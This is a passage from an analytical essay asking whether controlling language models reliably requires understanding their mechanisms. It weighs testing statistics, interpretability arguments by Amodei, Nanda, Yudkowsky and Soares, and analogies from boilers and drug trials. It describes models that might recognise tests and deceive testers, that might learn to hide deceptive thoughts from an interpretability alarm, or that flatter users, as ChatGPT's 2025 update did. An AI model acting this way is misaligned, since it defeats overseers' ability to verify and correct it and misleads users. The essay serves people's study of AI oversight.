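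This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but the model it requires is in the agent and describes the agent's environment. A language model that can complete long tasks may well contain a world model in this sense, but it doesn't follow that its developers need a model of the language model.

### What passing a test can establish

None of these theorems shows that people must understand a system's mechanism to control it. Developers might therefore hope to establish reliability by testing alone, and they can use statistics to work out the limits of this approach.

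Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value for which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for estimating the possible risk of a side effect that never occurred in the trials.

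If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. We could still expect up to 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a model can pass every test and still have a serious problem. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

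The testers also have to notice when the system fails. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for serious side effects if it reports that a drug had none. Likewise, a tester who can't tell working instructions for a weapon from nonsense may record a dangerous answer as harmless.

Developers can learn more from each test by recording more than whether the model passed. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they included more queries, and extrapolated from samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

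Like the rule of three, this method assumes that the tests resemble the model's actual use. Users may ask about things that no tester thought of, and attackers search for requests that make the model fail. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Suppose a model fails on every request in one unusual format, which accounts for one use in 10,000 but doesn't appear in any test. It could pass ten million tests, which would give an upper bound of 0.3 failures per million uses, and then fail about 100 times in the first million uses. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

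## The argument that reliable control requires understanding

A language model can pass ten million tests and still fail on a kind of request that none of them contained. Many people who want developers to understand their models begin with this problem. They rarely set out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a trained model, so nobody can tell from a design how it will behave.
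2. Tests cover only some of the situations that the model will face.
3. A model that can deceive its testers can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.
4. Only knowledge of the model's mechanisms can justify conclusions about what it will do in untested situations.
5. In some uses the stakes are so high that developers need to justify such conclusions before they release the model.

Therefore, developers need to know the model's mechanisms for those uses.

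The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. If developers need a well-founded prediction, and only one kind of knowledge can give them one, they need that kind of knowledge. The other premises make the fourth more plausible, because they show why developers can't get the prediction from a design or simply from good test results. But there might be other ways to get it, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that only one kind of knowledge can provide it.

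People sometimes draw stronger conclusions than the earlier premises support. For example, nobody designed yeast, but bakers used it successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can also learn something about millions of others.

Deception matters so much to the argument because test results are informative only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Even if developers choose test requests at random, a model that recognises tests can behave well in every one, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate then doesn't apply to its real use.

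The argument shows only that developers need understanding to be sure they control a model. They could have control without it. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request for as long as people use it, although nobody knows why, but its developers would have no good reason to count on that.

### Amodei's case for a brain scan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest statement of the argument in April 2025, in the essay that compares developers to gardeners. He thinks many of the risks of AI come from its opacity, including the risk that a model might come to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers who can't see how the model works struggle to predict such behaviour or rule it out. They also struggle to show that the danger is real, because they can't catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That leaves theoretical arguments,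 which some people find compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathises with both groups.

Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Users can trick a model into giving out dangerous information with a jailbreak, and developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. He adds that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its mistakes, and that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable.

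Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The questioner might learn something from how they answer, but couldn't rely on it. He wants developers to be able to look inside a model, much as doctors look inside a patient with an MRI scan. A doctor may scan a patient, prescribe a drug, and scan again to see whether it is working. Developers would similarly examine a model for tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks, then train it further and examine it again.

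The scan would have to stay independent of the training. Amodei likens it to a hidden test set, the examples that developers keep out of a model's training to check what it has really learned. If developers rewarded a model for good scans, it might learn to produce them while remaining deceitful. Even consulting the scans when deciding what to change would slowly make them less independent of the training, so he advises developers not to do it too often.

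Years earlier, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah had also wanted researchers to practise finding problems in models that someone had made difficult to inspect. He hoped that developers would eventually understand why their models work well enough to design them deliberately instead of by trial and error.

Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the company's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort to work that can help with safety sooner. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.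 He supported controls on chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability.

Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But people can stop being totally ignorant long before they have a complete explanation, and he says every advance helps. In his footnotes he accepts that people sometimes control systems they understand only "at the level of principles", such as economies, and that interpretability is not the only way to reduce the risks. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the numbered argument's. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, missed this at first. He wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception,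 then added a note that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

### Kästner and Crook, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Kästner and Crook argue more from the number of possible inputs than from deception. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens, so developers can never test more than a tiny fraction of them. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport that scans for weapons with a system like CLIP, which mistook an apple for a phone because of a label. A passenger might get a gun through by sticking the right label on it.

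They call knowledge of how a system's parts work together a "necessary complementary strategy" to testing. They admit that it is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. For technologies whose effects would be hard to reverse, they suggest requiring some mechanistic explanation before adoption. They see the resulting delay as an advantage because it would give slow democratic politics time to react.

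In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue, as quoted in a Lawfare review, that if anyone builds one with current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. Their conclusion also depends on premises about what a superintelligence would want and be able to do. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review, Clara Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

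Yudkowsky and Soares set a demanding standard for understanding. Their example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be.

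*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that engineers can't perfect AI the way they perfected submarines. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers improved them by learning from these accidents. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the accident.

In his review of the book, Steven Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in their tests. They can still calculate a precise route that no craft has flown because they know the laws that govern its motion. The fourth premise requires comparable knowledge of language models. Even so, Adler notes, the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its engineers did not anticipate.

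Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that seeing what a model is thinking would be enough to control it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* they imagine an alarm that goes off whenever a model has a deceptive thought. Developers might train the model until the alarm stopped, which could teach it to hide its thoughts better. They still wouldn't know how to make a model that cares about the right things. If they had built the model on a mature theory of intelligence, they might be able to find and fix the flaw in their design. Since no such theory exists, Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

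### Pope Leo's appeal and its critics

Pope Leo XIV made a different case for interpretability research in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI released on 25 May 2026. He writes in section 98 that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that people know very little about the systems' internal representations. The programmer Simon Willison singled out this section as a useful description of the problem. According to The Decoder, Olah similarly said at the launch that nobody engineers these systems the way they would a bridge or an aeroplane.

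Leo calls for more research because he thinks people have to know how AI works before they can judge it morally. He starts from the same premise as the argument about control but draws a different conclusion. Understanding could be necessary for moral judgement even if developers could control their models without it.

In their essay *Reify This*, Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht (2026) criticise the appeal to understanding. They accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a tangible thing. They compare this mainly to early research on intelligence, in which psychologists collected people's scores on many tests, summarised the correlations in a single number, g, and then treated g as something in the mind that caused the scores. Weatherby and colleagues think sparse autoencoders summarise a model's activations in much the same way, and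 that researchers then let a language model name the resulting patterns. In one case, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words". They add that researchers at different laboratories still disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

The comparison is fair when applied to the labels. But researchers can change a feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted, which the psychologists could not do with g. That is how they got Claude to give a different year for a journal. Weatherby and colleagues discuss one such experiment, involving the Golden Gate Bridge, and regard it as cherry-picked. If their criticism holds for the field in general, researchers understand models even less well than they think. The understanding needed for reliable control would then be harder to get, but just as necessary.

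### Objections to the premises

Weatherby and colleagues also object that people do design language models. People design the architecture and the training program, but the first premise is about the learned mechanisms, such as Claude's way of adding, which nobody designed. A fairer question is why that should matter. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that people can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works. Gardeners can still rely on the plant to produce tomatoes because it is much like the one they grew last year, whereas developers keep replacing their models with new ones that may differ in unknown ways.

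Tests are a good guide to a model's behaviour only if they resemble its use, and developers can't always tell whether they do. An opponent might overlook this difficulty and call the second premise true but harmless, because all evidence about the future comes from a limited number of cases. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model could pass any number of tests on photographs of fishermen with their catch and then fail to recognise a fish in the sea.

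Developers can also learn from failures after release. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI tested the update beforehand, but learned only from users' reports that it flattered people extravagantly and urged them to act on impulse. Goodfire takes this as a reason to look inside models, but it also shows that developers could notice and correct a fault without doing so. They couldn't wait for complaints, though, if the fault were helping someone to release a virus.

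The premise about deception concerns only what a deceptive model could do, and that is enough to stop good test results from ruling deception out. It doesn't assume that models are inclined to deceive. Some people reject the premise because they doubt that inclination, and Amodei himself wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of it in truly real-world settings. A better objection is that testers can make deceiving them difficult. Nanda suggests asking many copies of a model the same questions while they can't coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies. Testers could also edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. A model that could never tell tests from real use would have to behave well in both. But the developers would need to know that it couldn't tell, and they couldn't find out by asking it.

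The fourth premise is false as it stands. If a model has no access to email, its developers know from the software around the model that it will not send a harmful email, whatever goes on inside the model. But such limits make a model less useful, and they don't prevent it from giving harmful advice.

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, objects more broadly that an advanced AI acting in a complex environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to predict what it will do than to run it. He sees more hope in coarse-grained models, which ignore most of the details. For example, a shopkeeper can predict that she will sell fewer umbrellas at a higher price without knowing anything about her customers' brains.

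But knowledge of a mechanism can be coarse too. Someone who knows that the ten-weight network compares two numbers can predict its answer for a new pair without tracing every step. And the shopkeeper's rule comes from watching many customers who had no reason to mislead her, whereas a rule inferred from a deceptive model's behaviour would hold only until the model had a reason to break it.

Nanda has a different complaint about the fourth premise. He calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" to dismiss tests as fallible while trusting interpretability, whose tools also miss things. To conclude that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to show that it contains no mechanism for deception, and he asks whether that would require understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. Below his post, one reader suggests that people who understood 99.9 per cent could run only that part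 and leave out the rest, where the deception might be. Another comment raises the worry that many parts that each make sense could still add up to something unexpected. Partial knowledge of a model's mechanisms therefore has the same weakness as a limited set of tests, because failing to find a problem doesn't show that there is none.

Developers may need more certainty than they can get. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither tests nor interpretability to provide it against a superintelligence. In his view, people can then refrain from building one, rely on less advanced AI to find better methods, or take the risk. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the AI companies don't dispute that they lack an exact understanding of their models, but argue that they don't need a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares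 accept that understanding is needed and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

### Three claims about necessity

These authors disagree partly because they defend different claims. Understanding might be necessary for any control, necessary only for assurance when the stakes are high, or helpful but not necessary.

Hardly anyone argues outright that any control over a language model requires understanding how it works. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), of the AI company Lexsi Labs, come closest in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They call internal transparency "a basic requirement for building aligned systems", without limiting this to high-stakes cases. Yet they accept that training on people's ratings improves models' outputs, which is already a degree of control. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling explanations of a model that fail under scrutiny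 and could give auditors false confidence.

Sharkey and colleagues write that a model can be capable without people understanding its mechanisms, but that understanding them would permit better control and monitoring. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control. Understanding in this sense almost necessarily improves control, but the definition leaves open whether developers could get equally good control in another way. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is the most sceptical source, and suggests that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

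| Author | Is understanding necessary? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | Yes, for any aligned system | Other training methods do improve outputs |
| Kästner and Crook | Yes, when the stakes are high | Developers need tests as well |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, for superintelligence | Reading a model's thoughts would not be enough |
| Amodei | Some is, for very powerful AI | Every advance helps, and other tools matter too |
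| Sharkey and colleagues | Not for capability | It would improve control |
| Nanda | No, only helpful | No method is highly reliable, so developers should combine several |

### A dog, an employee and a drug

Not all control requires understanding mechanisms. People taught dogs to sit by rewarding them long before anyone studied brains. But a dog that never touches the food on the table while its owner is watching may take it as soon as the owner leaves the room. The owner can solve this problem without neuroscience by putting the food away. Discovering the problem also does little harm, since the owner loses only a dinner.

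An employee is a harder case, because people can deceive on purpose and do far more damage. A bank clerk may work honestly through a trial period to steal later. Nobody can explain mechanistically how the clerk's brain works or even, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, how people write. Banks still trust clerks with large sums. They know a good deal about what people want and fear, can threaten a thief with prison, and can require two signatures for a large payment.

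The bank example shows that people can get considerable assurance without knowing the mechanism, but parts of it don't carry over to language models. Experience with people may be a poor guide to a system that recognises fish by the fingers holding them. A second signature helps because two clerks are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time, but two copies of a model have the same weights and may fail on the same request. Banks can also tolerate some theft and insure against it, but nobody can do either with human extinction.

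Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. Relying on testing alone works here, even with lives at stake, partly because a drug can't behave differently in a trial and partly because later patients have bodies much like those of the trial patients.

Trials can't cover every combination of drugs, though. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's head, Eric Ho, compares models to drugs and says that besides running clinical trials, people can look at how drugs interact at the molecular and cellular level. A doctor who knows that one drug stops the liver from breaking down another can predict that the two will be dangerous together, even if no trial has combined them. The doctor can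 make this prediction without knowing how either drug relieves symptoms.

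## Building capable systems without understanding them

For decades, researchers who tried to build language technology on an understanding of language mostly did worse than rivals who collected more data, even though experts told those rivals they were on the wrong track. People who doubt that control requires understanding can point to this history and ask why control should be different.

### Counting words instead of writing grammars

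In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA began a six-year project on machines that understand speech. Most of the teams relied on templates and hand-written rules, and several universities supplied linguists as consultants. IBM started its own group in 1972, and the information theorist Frederick Jelinek soon took charge of it. As Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), the group treated speech as a message that arrives through a noisy channel. The recogniser receives a sound A and looks for the word sequence W that most probably produced it, which is the one that maximises

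P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would make this sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, so the choice between them depends on the second factor.

A linguist at IBM offered to "just make a little grammar" for the second factor, but never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a collection of text. Raw counts give a probability of zero to any three words that never occur together in the collection, so the recogniser would get them wrong every time. The group therefore mixed in cruder counts. Suppose "soup" never follows "ate purple" in the collection, but makes up 1 per cent of the words after "purple" and 0.01 per cent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability after "ate purple" is

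0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00301

The IBM researchers were "sure" that using grammar would work better than these crude counts, and they paid for a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked by hand. But when they added the parts of speech of the preceding words, the predictions didn't improve.

Jelinek considers Dragon, which used the same kind of statistics, clearly the best system in the ARPA project. He is not a neutral judge, since IBM later hired Dragon's two inventors. In 1987 his group extended the method to translation, using the Canadian parliament's records in English and French, although none of them spoke French when they started. A reviewer rejected their first results, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science". By 2009 the statistical approach dominated both speech recognition and translation.

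The group had a theory of communication. It also used some knowledge of speech, such as the fact that neighbouring sounds affect one another, but it worked without an account of how people put English sentences together.

### Accuracy first

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made a general case for working this way. He described two cultures among people who analyse data. The first, to which he thought 98 per cent of statisticians belonged, assumes a fairly simple formula for how nature produced the data and estimates that formula's parameters. The second treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases accurately.

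Breiman's main evidence came from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. People can easily read a single tree. A random forest consists of many trees, perhaps 100, each grown with some randomness, which vote on the answer. In a letter-recognition test, a single tree got 12.4 per cent wrong and a forest 3.4 per cent. For breast cancer the error fell from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent, but for diabetes it fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why a method works.

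Breiman still wanted to understand the data. One of his examples concerned 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 had died. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. A standard statistical formula was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, and a random forest 12.3 per cent. Breiman then scrambled one measurement at a time to see how much worse the forest's predictions became. Two measurements, which largely duplicated each other, accounted for nearly all of its success. Neither had ranked among the most important in the standard formula. People may therefore learn more about a disease from a model that nobody can read than from a readable model that predicts badly.

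Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, researchers at Google, reached a similar conclusion about language. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) argues that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages, which were full of spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. Translation systems of the time mostly memorised phrases and used general rules only where these improved the result. The article also describes a program that removed unwanted objects from photographs and filled the gaps with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

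Halevy and colleagues explain that speech recognition and translation succeeded first because people transcribe and translate every day, which gives programs plenty of examples to learn from. Relying on such examples has a limit, because developers can't collect examples of people responding well to a situation that has never arisen.

### Norvig's reply to Chomsky

In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised research of this kind. He said that researchers counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, which he thought was new in the history of science. Peter Norvig (2011) replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which takes its two cultures from Breiman.

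Norvig first defended the engineering. By his count, every major search engine and speech recogniser learned from data and used probabilities. Of the roughly 4,000 language pairs that translation programs covered, a statistical system was the best for every pair except Japanese and English, where it roughly tied with a hybrid. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before he switched to statistical methods.

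Norvig also challenged Chomsky's best-known example. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either sequence. He therefore doubted that statistics could tell them apart. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it assigned the first sequence a probability about 10,000 times higher than the second.

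But he conceded another of Chomsky's points, that a model that looks back a fixed number of words will fail on some sentences. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times the speaker says "ever", and with enough repetitions "she" is too far back for the model to use. Chomsky had found this flaw by thinking about grammar. More data would not have fixed it, so researchers needed other types of model.

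Norvig concluded only that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" that a model is also good science. Chomsky's deeper complaint, that such models don't explain language, could be right even if they all worked perfectly.

### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the same thing had happened throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes their system. Sutton says this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as though the amount available to them were fixed.

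He gives four examples. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won. In computer vision, researchers abandoned programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes in favor of neural networks that learn what to look for.

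Sutton chose these examples to make his point, and they don't show that human knowledge is useless. He notes that modern vision networks still have a few built-in ideas about images. His advice is about what to put into a training program, not whether to examine the trained model afterwards. He does give a reason to expect that examination to be hard. He thinks that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

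The record has become more impressive since then. In October 2026, AI models settled a major question about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes exponential time in the worst case, at least cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1.

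The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted this hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. For example, if the exponent were the square root of n, going from 100 variables to 400 would only double it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer had checked OpenAI's proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could check and simplify the proof without knowing how the model had found it.

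A sceptic can argue that following instructions, refusing to help with a nerve agent and admitting a mistake are, like translation, things a model can do well or badly. On this view, training has produced abilities that experts thought would need a theory, so it may well produce these too, and anyone who claims that good behaviour is an exception has to explain why.

### Why steamboats stopped exploding

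People have also used dangerous machines without a theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot first analysed how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists didn't state the main laws of thermodynamics until around 1850.

By that time steamboats had been exploding for decades. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites one historian's estimate that about 3,270 people in the United States died this way between 1816 and 1848. People disagreed about the cause. Some thought water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. Others believed water touching very hot metal turned into steam all at once, and many boatmen were sure that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

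In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the researchers built a small boiler out of glass so that they could watch the water, and another out of iron. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry.

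The researchers found that all three theories were wrong. The water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. The researchers also found that heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. This helps explain why most explosions happened at or near a dock. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, and the water level fell and exposed hot metal.

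Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should look for, and their only income was a $5 fee the boat's owner paid for each inspection. In 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law, and passenger steamers could not get their papers until they complied. Inspectors now had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The law also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers.

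The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for boats on the western rivers.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37, before the first law | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10 | 83 |
| 1847–51, before the second law | 9 | 105 |
| 1856–60, after the second law | 2 | 29 |

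Boats were becoming safer long before the law required much. Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, and found no sign that the first law made a difference. After the second law, explosions fell well below the trend. In 1853 they would have expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, but there were 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with 3.7 expected and 2.2 observed. They think the second law probably caused the drop, but can't rule out other causes.

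Much of the earlier improvement came from craftsmen who made parts more precisely and boilers easier to clean. Around 1850 many boats also got a separate pump that kept feeding the boiler at the dock. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the laws did, but their figures don't show this. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people went on arguing about the causes of explosions until the government reissued the findings in 1849. Scientific devices also failed sometimes, as the Evans safety guard did in the story Bernhardt (2008) tells in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*.

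Practice and testing made boilers safer, with little help from thermodynamics, and the second statute made sure that owners tested them. But people still needed some knowledge of boilers to judge whether they were running the right test. If exploding hydrogen had caused the accidents, filling a boiler with cold water under pressure would have revealed nothing. A committee in Philadelphia had already recommended pressure tests in 1817, by analogy with gun barrels, but the experiments in the quarry gave a much better reason to trust them.

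A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure in a test will very probably hold its working pressure the next day. It is hard to get the same assurance from testing a language model, because requests can't be ranked on a single scale as pressures can. A model that resists an elaborate jailbreak may still comply with a simple request in a rare language.

### Medicines and the value of a trial

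In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, it can matter more to confirm that a method gives accurate results than to explain how it does so. He draws on medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises people's moods. He adds that a convincing theory can discourage people from checking whether a treatment works.

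The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how dangerous it can be to act on a partial understanding of a system. Patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to save lives. In the trial's 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the beats, but wrong to expect that this would prevent deaths.

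Testing can also fail if it leaves out the people who will be harmed. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative and seemed remarkably safe for adults, but it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which it does this until 2010, but governments acted long before then. In 1962 the United States required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it, and regulators later asked for tests on pregnant animals. As with boilers, better tests and laws that enforced them protected people sooner than theory did, though each new test covered a danger that people already knew about.

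London was writing about systems for particular medical tasks, such as diagnosis, and he wants people to use them only for tasks on which someone has confirmed their accuracy. This advice is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays but much harder to follow with a chatbot, because its users decide what the task is.

### Potts on the uses of analysis

Christopher Potts, a linguist who studies language models, thinks the objection underestimates how much analysis has contributed to progress. He answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). To those who cite the Bitter Lesson, he replies that researchers can learn from a model without building human knowledge into the next one.

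Potts's main example is how models keep track of word order. Attention treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens unless the model has information about their positions. Early models added a separate vector for each position. This works poorly for texts longer than those in the training data, because the later positions in these longer texts never appeared in training. Researchers found better schemes by studying what models had learned, and these helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts says that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

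He also mentions induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", they help the model continue the next "Mrs" with "Dursley". Their discovery led to improvements in state space models, a rival architecture that carries a running summary of the text.

These examples show that analysis can make models more capable, but not that it was necessary, since others might have found the same designs by trial and error. Potts also uses the term "interpretability" broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition. The work on positions was interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it didn't require a full account of a model.

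Potts is much less confident about safety. He writes that the gains so far seem to come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting the training and designing robust software around the model. For example, OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's flattery without identifying any mechanism inside the model, as far as the public knows. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it fail. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop working as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them.

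### One success and one failure

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If a computer can check the proofs, people can let the model try 5,000 times and discard the failures, with a 99.3 per cent chance of getting at least one correct proof. If another model does something catastrophic in one use out of 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 5,000 uses is also 99.3 per cent, and discarding the model's output would not undo it.

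Most of the successes in this history, like the proof, did not require the system to be right every time. A chess program can lose some games and still win the match. A speech recogniser is useful even if it regularly mishears a word, and one correct algorithm for 3-SAT is enough, however many wrong ones the model tried first. These successes show that people can make a system do something difficult without understanding its mechanism. But they reflect the system's best or average results, whereas reliable control depends on how often it fails, including in situations nobody has tested.

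To get from capability to control, the sceptic must therefore also assume that a model that behaves well where people have measured it will fail rarely enough where they haven't. Breiman's own work shows why this assumption needs an argument. The theory behind his second culture assumes that future cases come from the same source as the data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 different solutions, all with about the same test error. They might still have behaved quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

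A particular system could still behave in use as it did in testing, and steamboat inspectors had good reason to expect this of a boiler that had passed its pressure test. Developers who want to control a language model without understanding it need a comparable reason to expect that it will respond to unfamiliar requests as it did to the ones they tested.

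## Controlling models by training and testing alone

Developers usually change a chatbot's behaviour by changing its training, testing the result and training it again. The large AI companies have done this for years, so there is now a good deal of evidence about how well behaviour learned in training carries over to other situations.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

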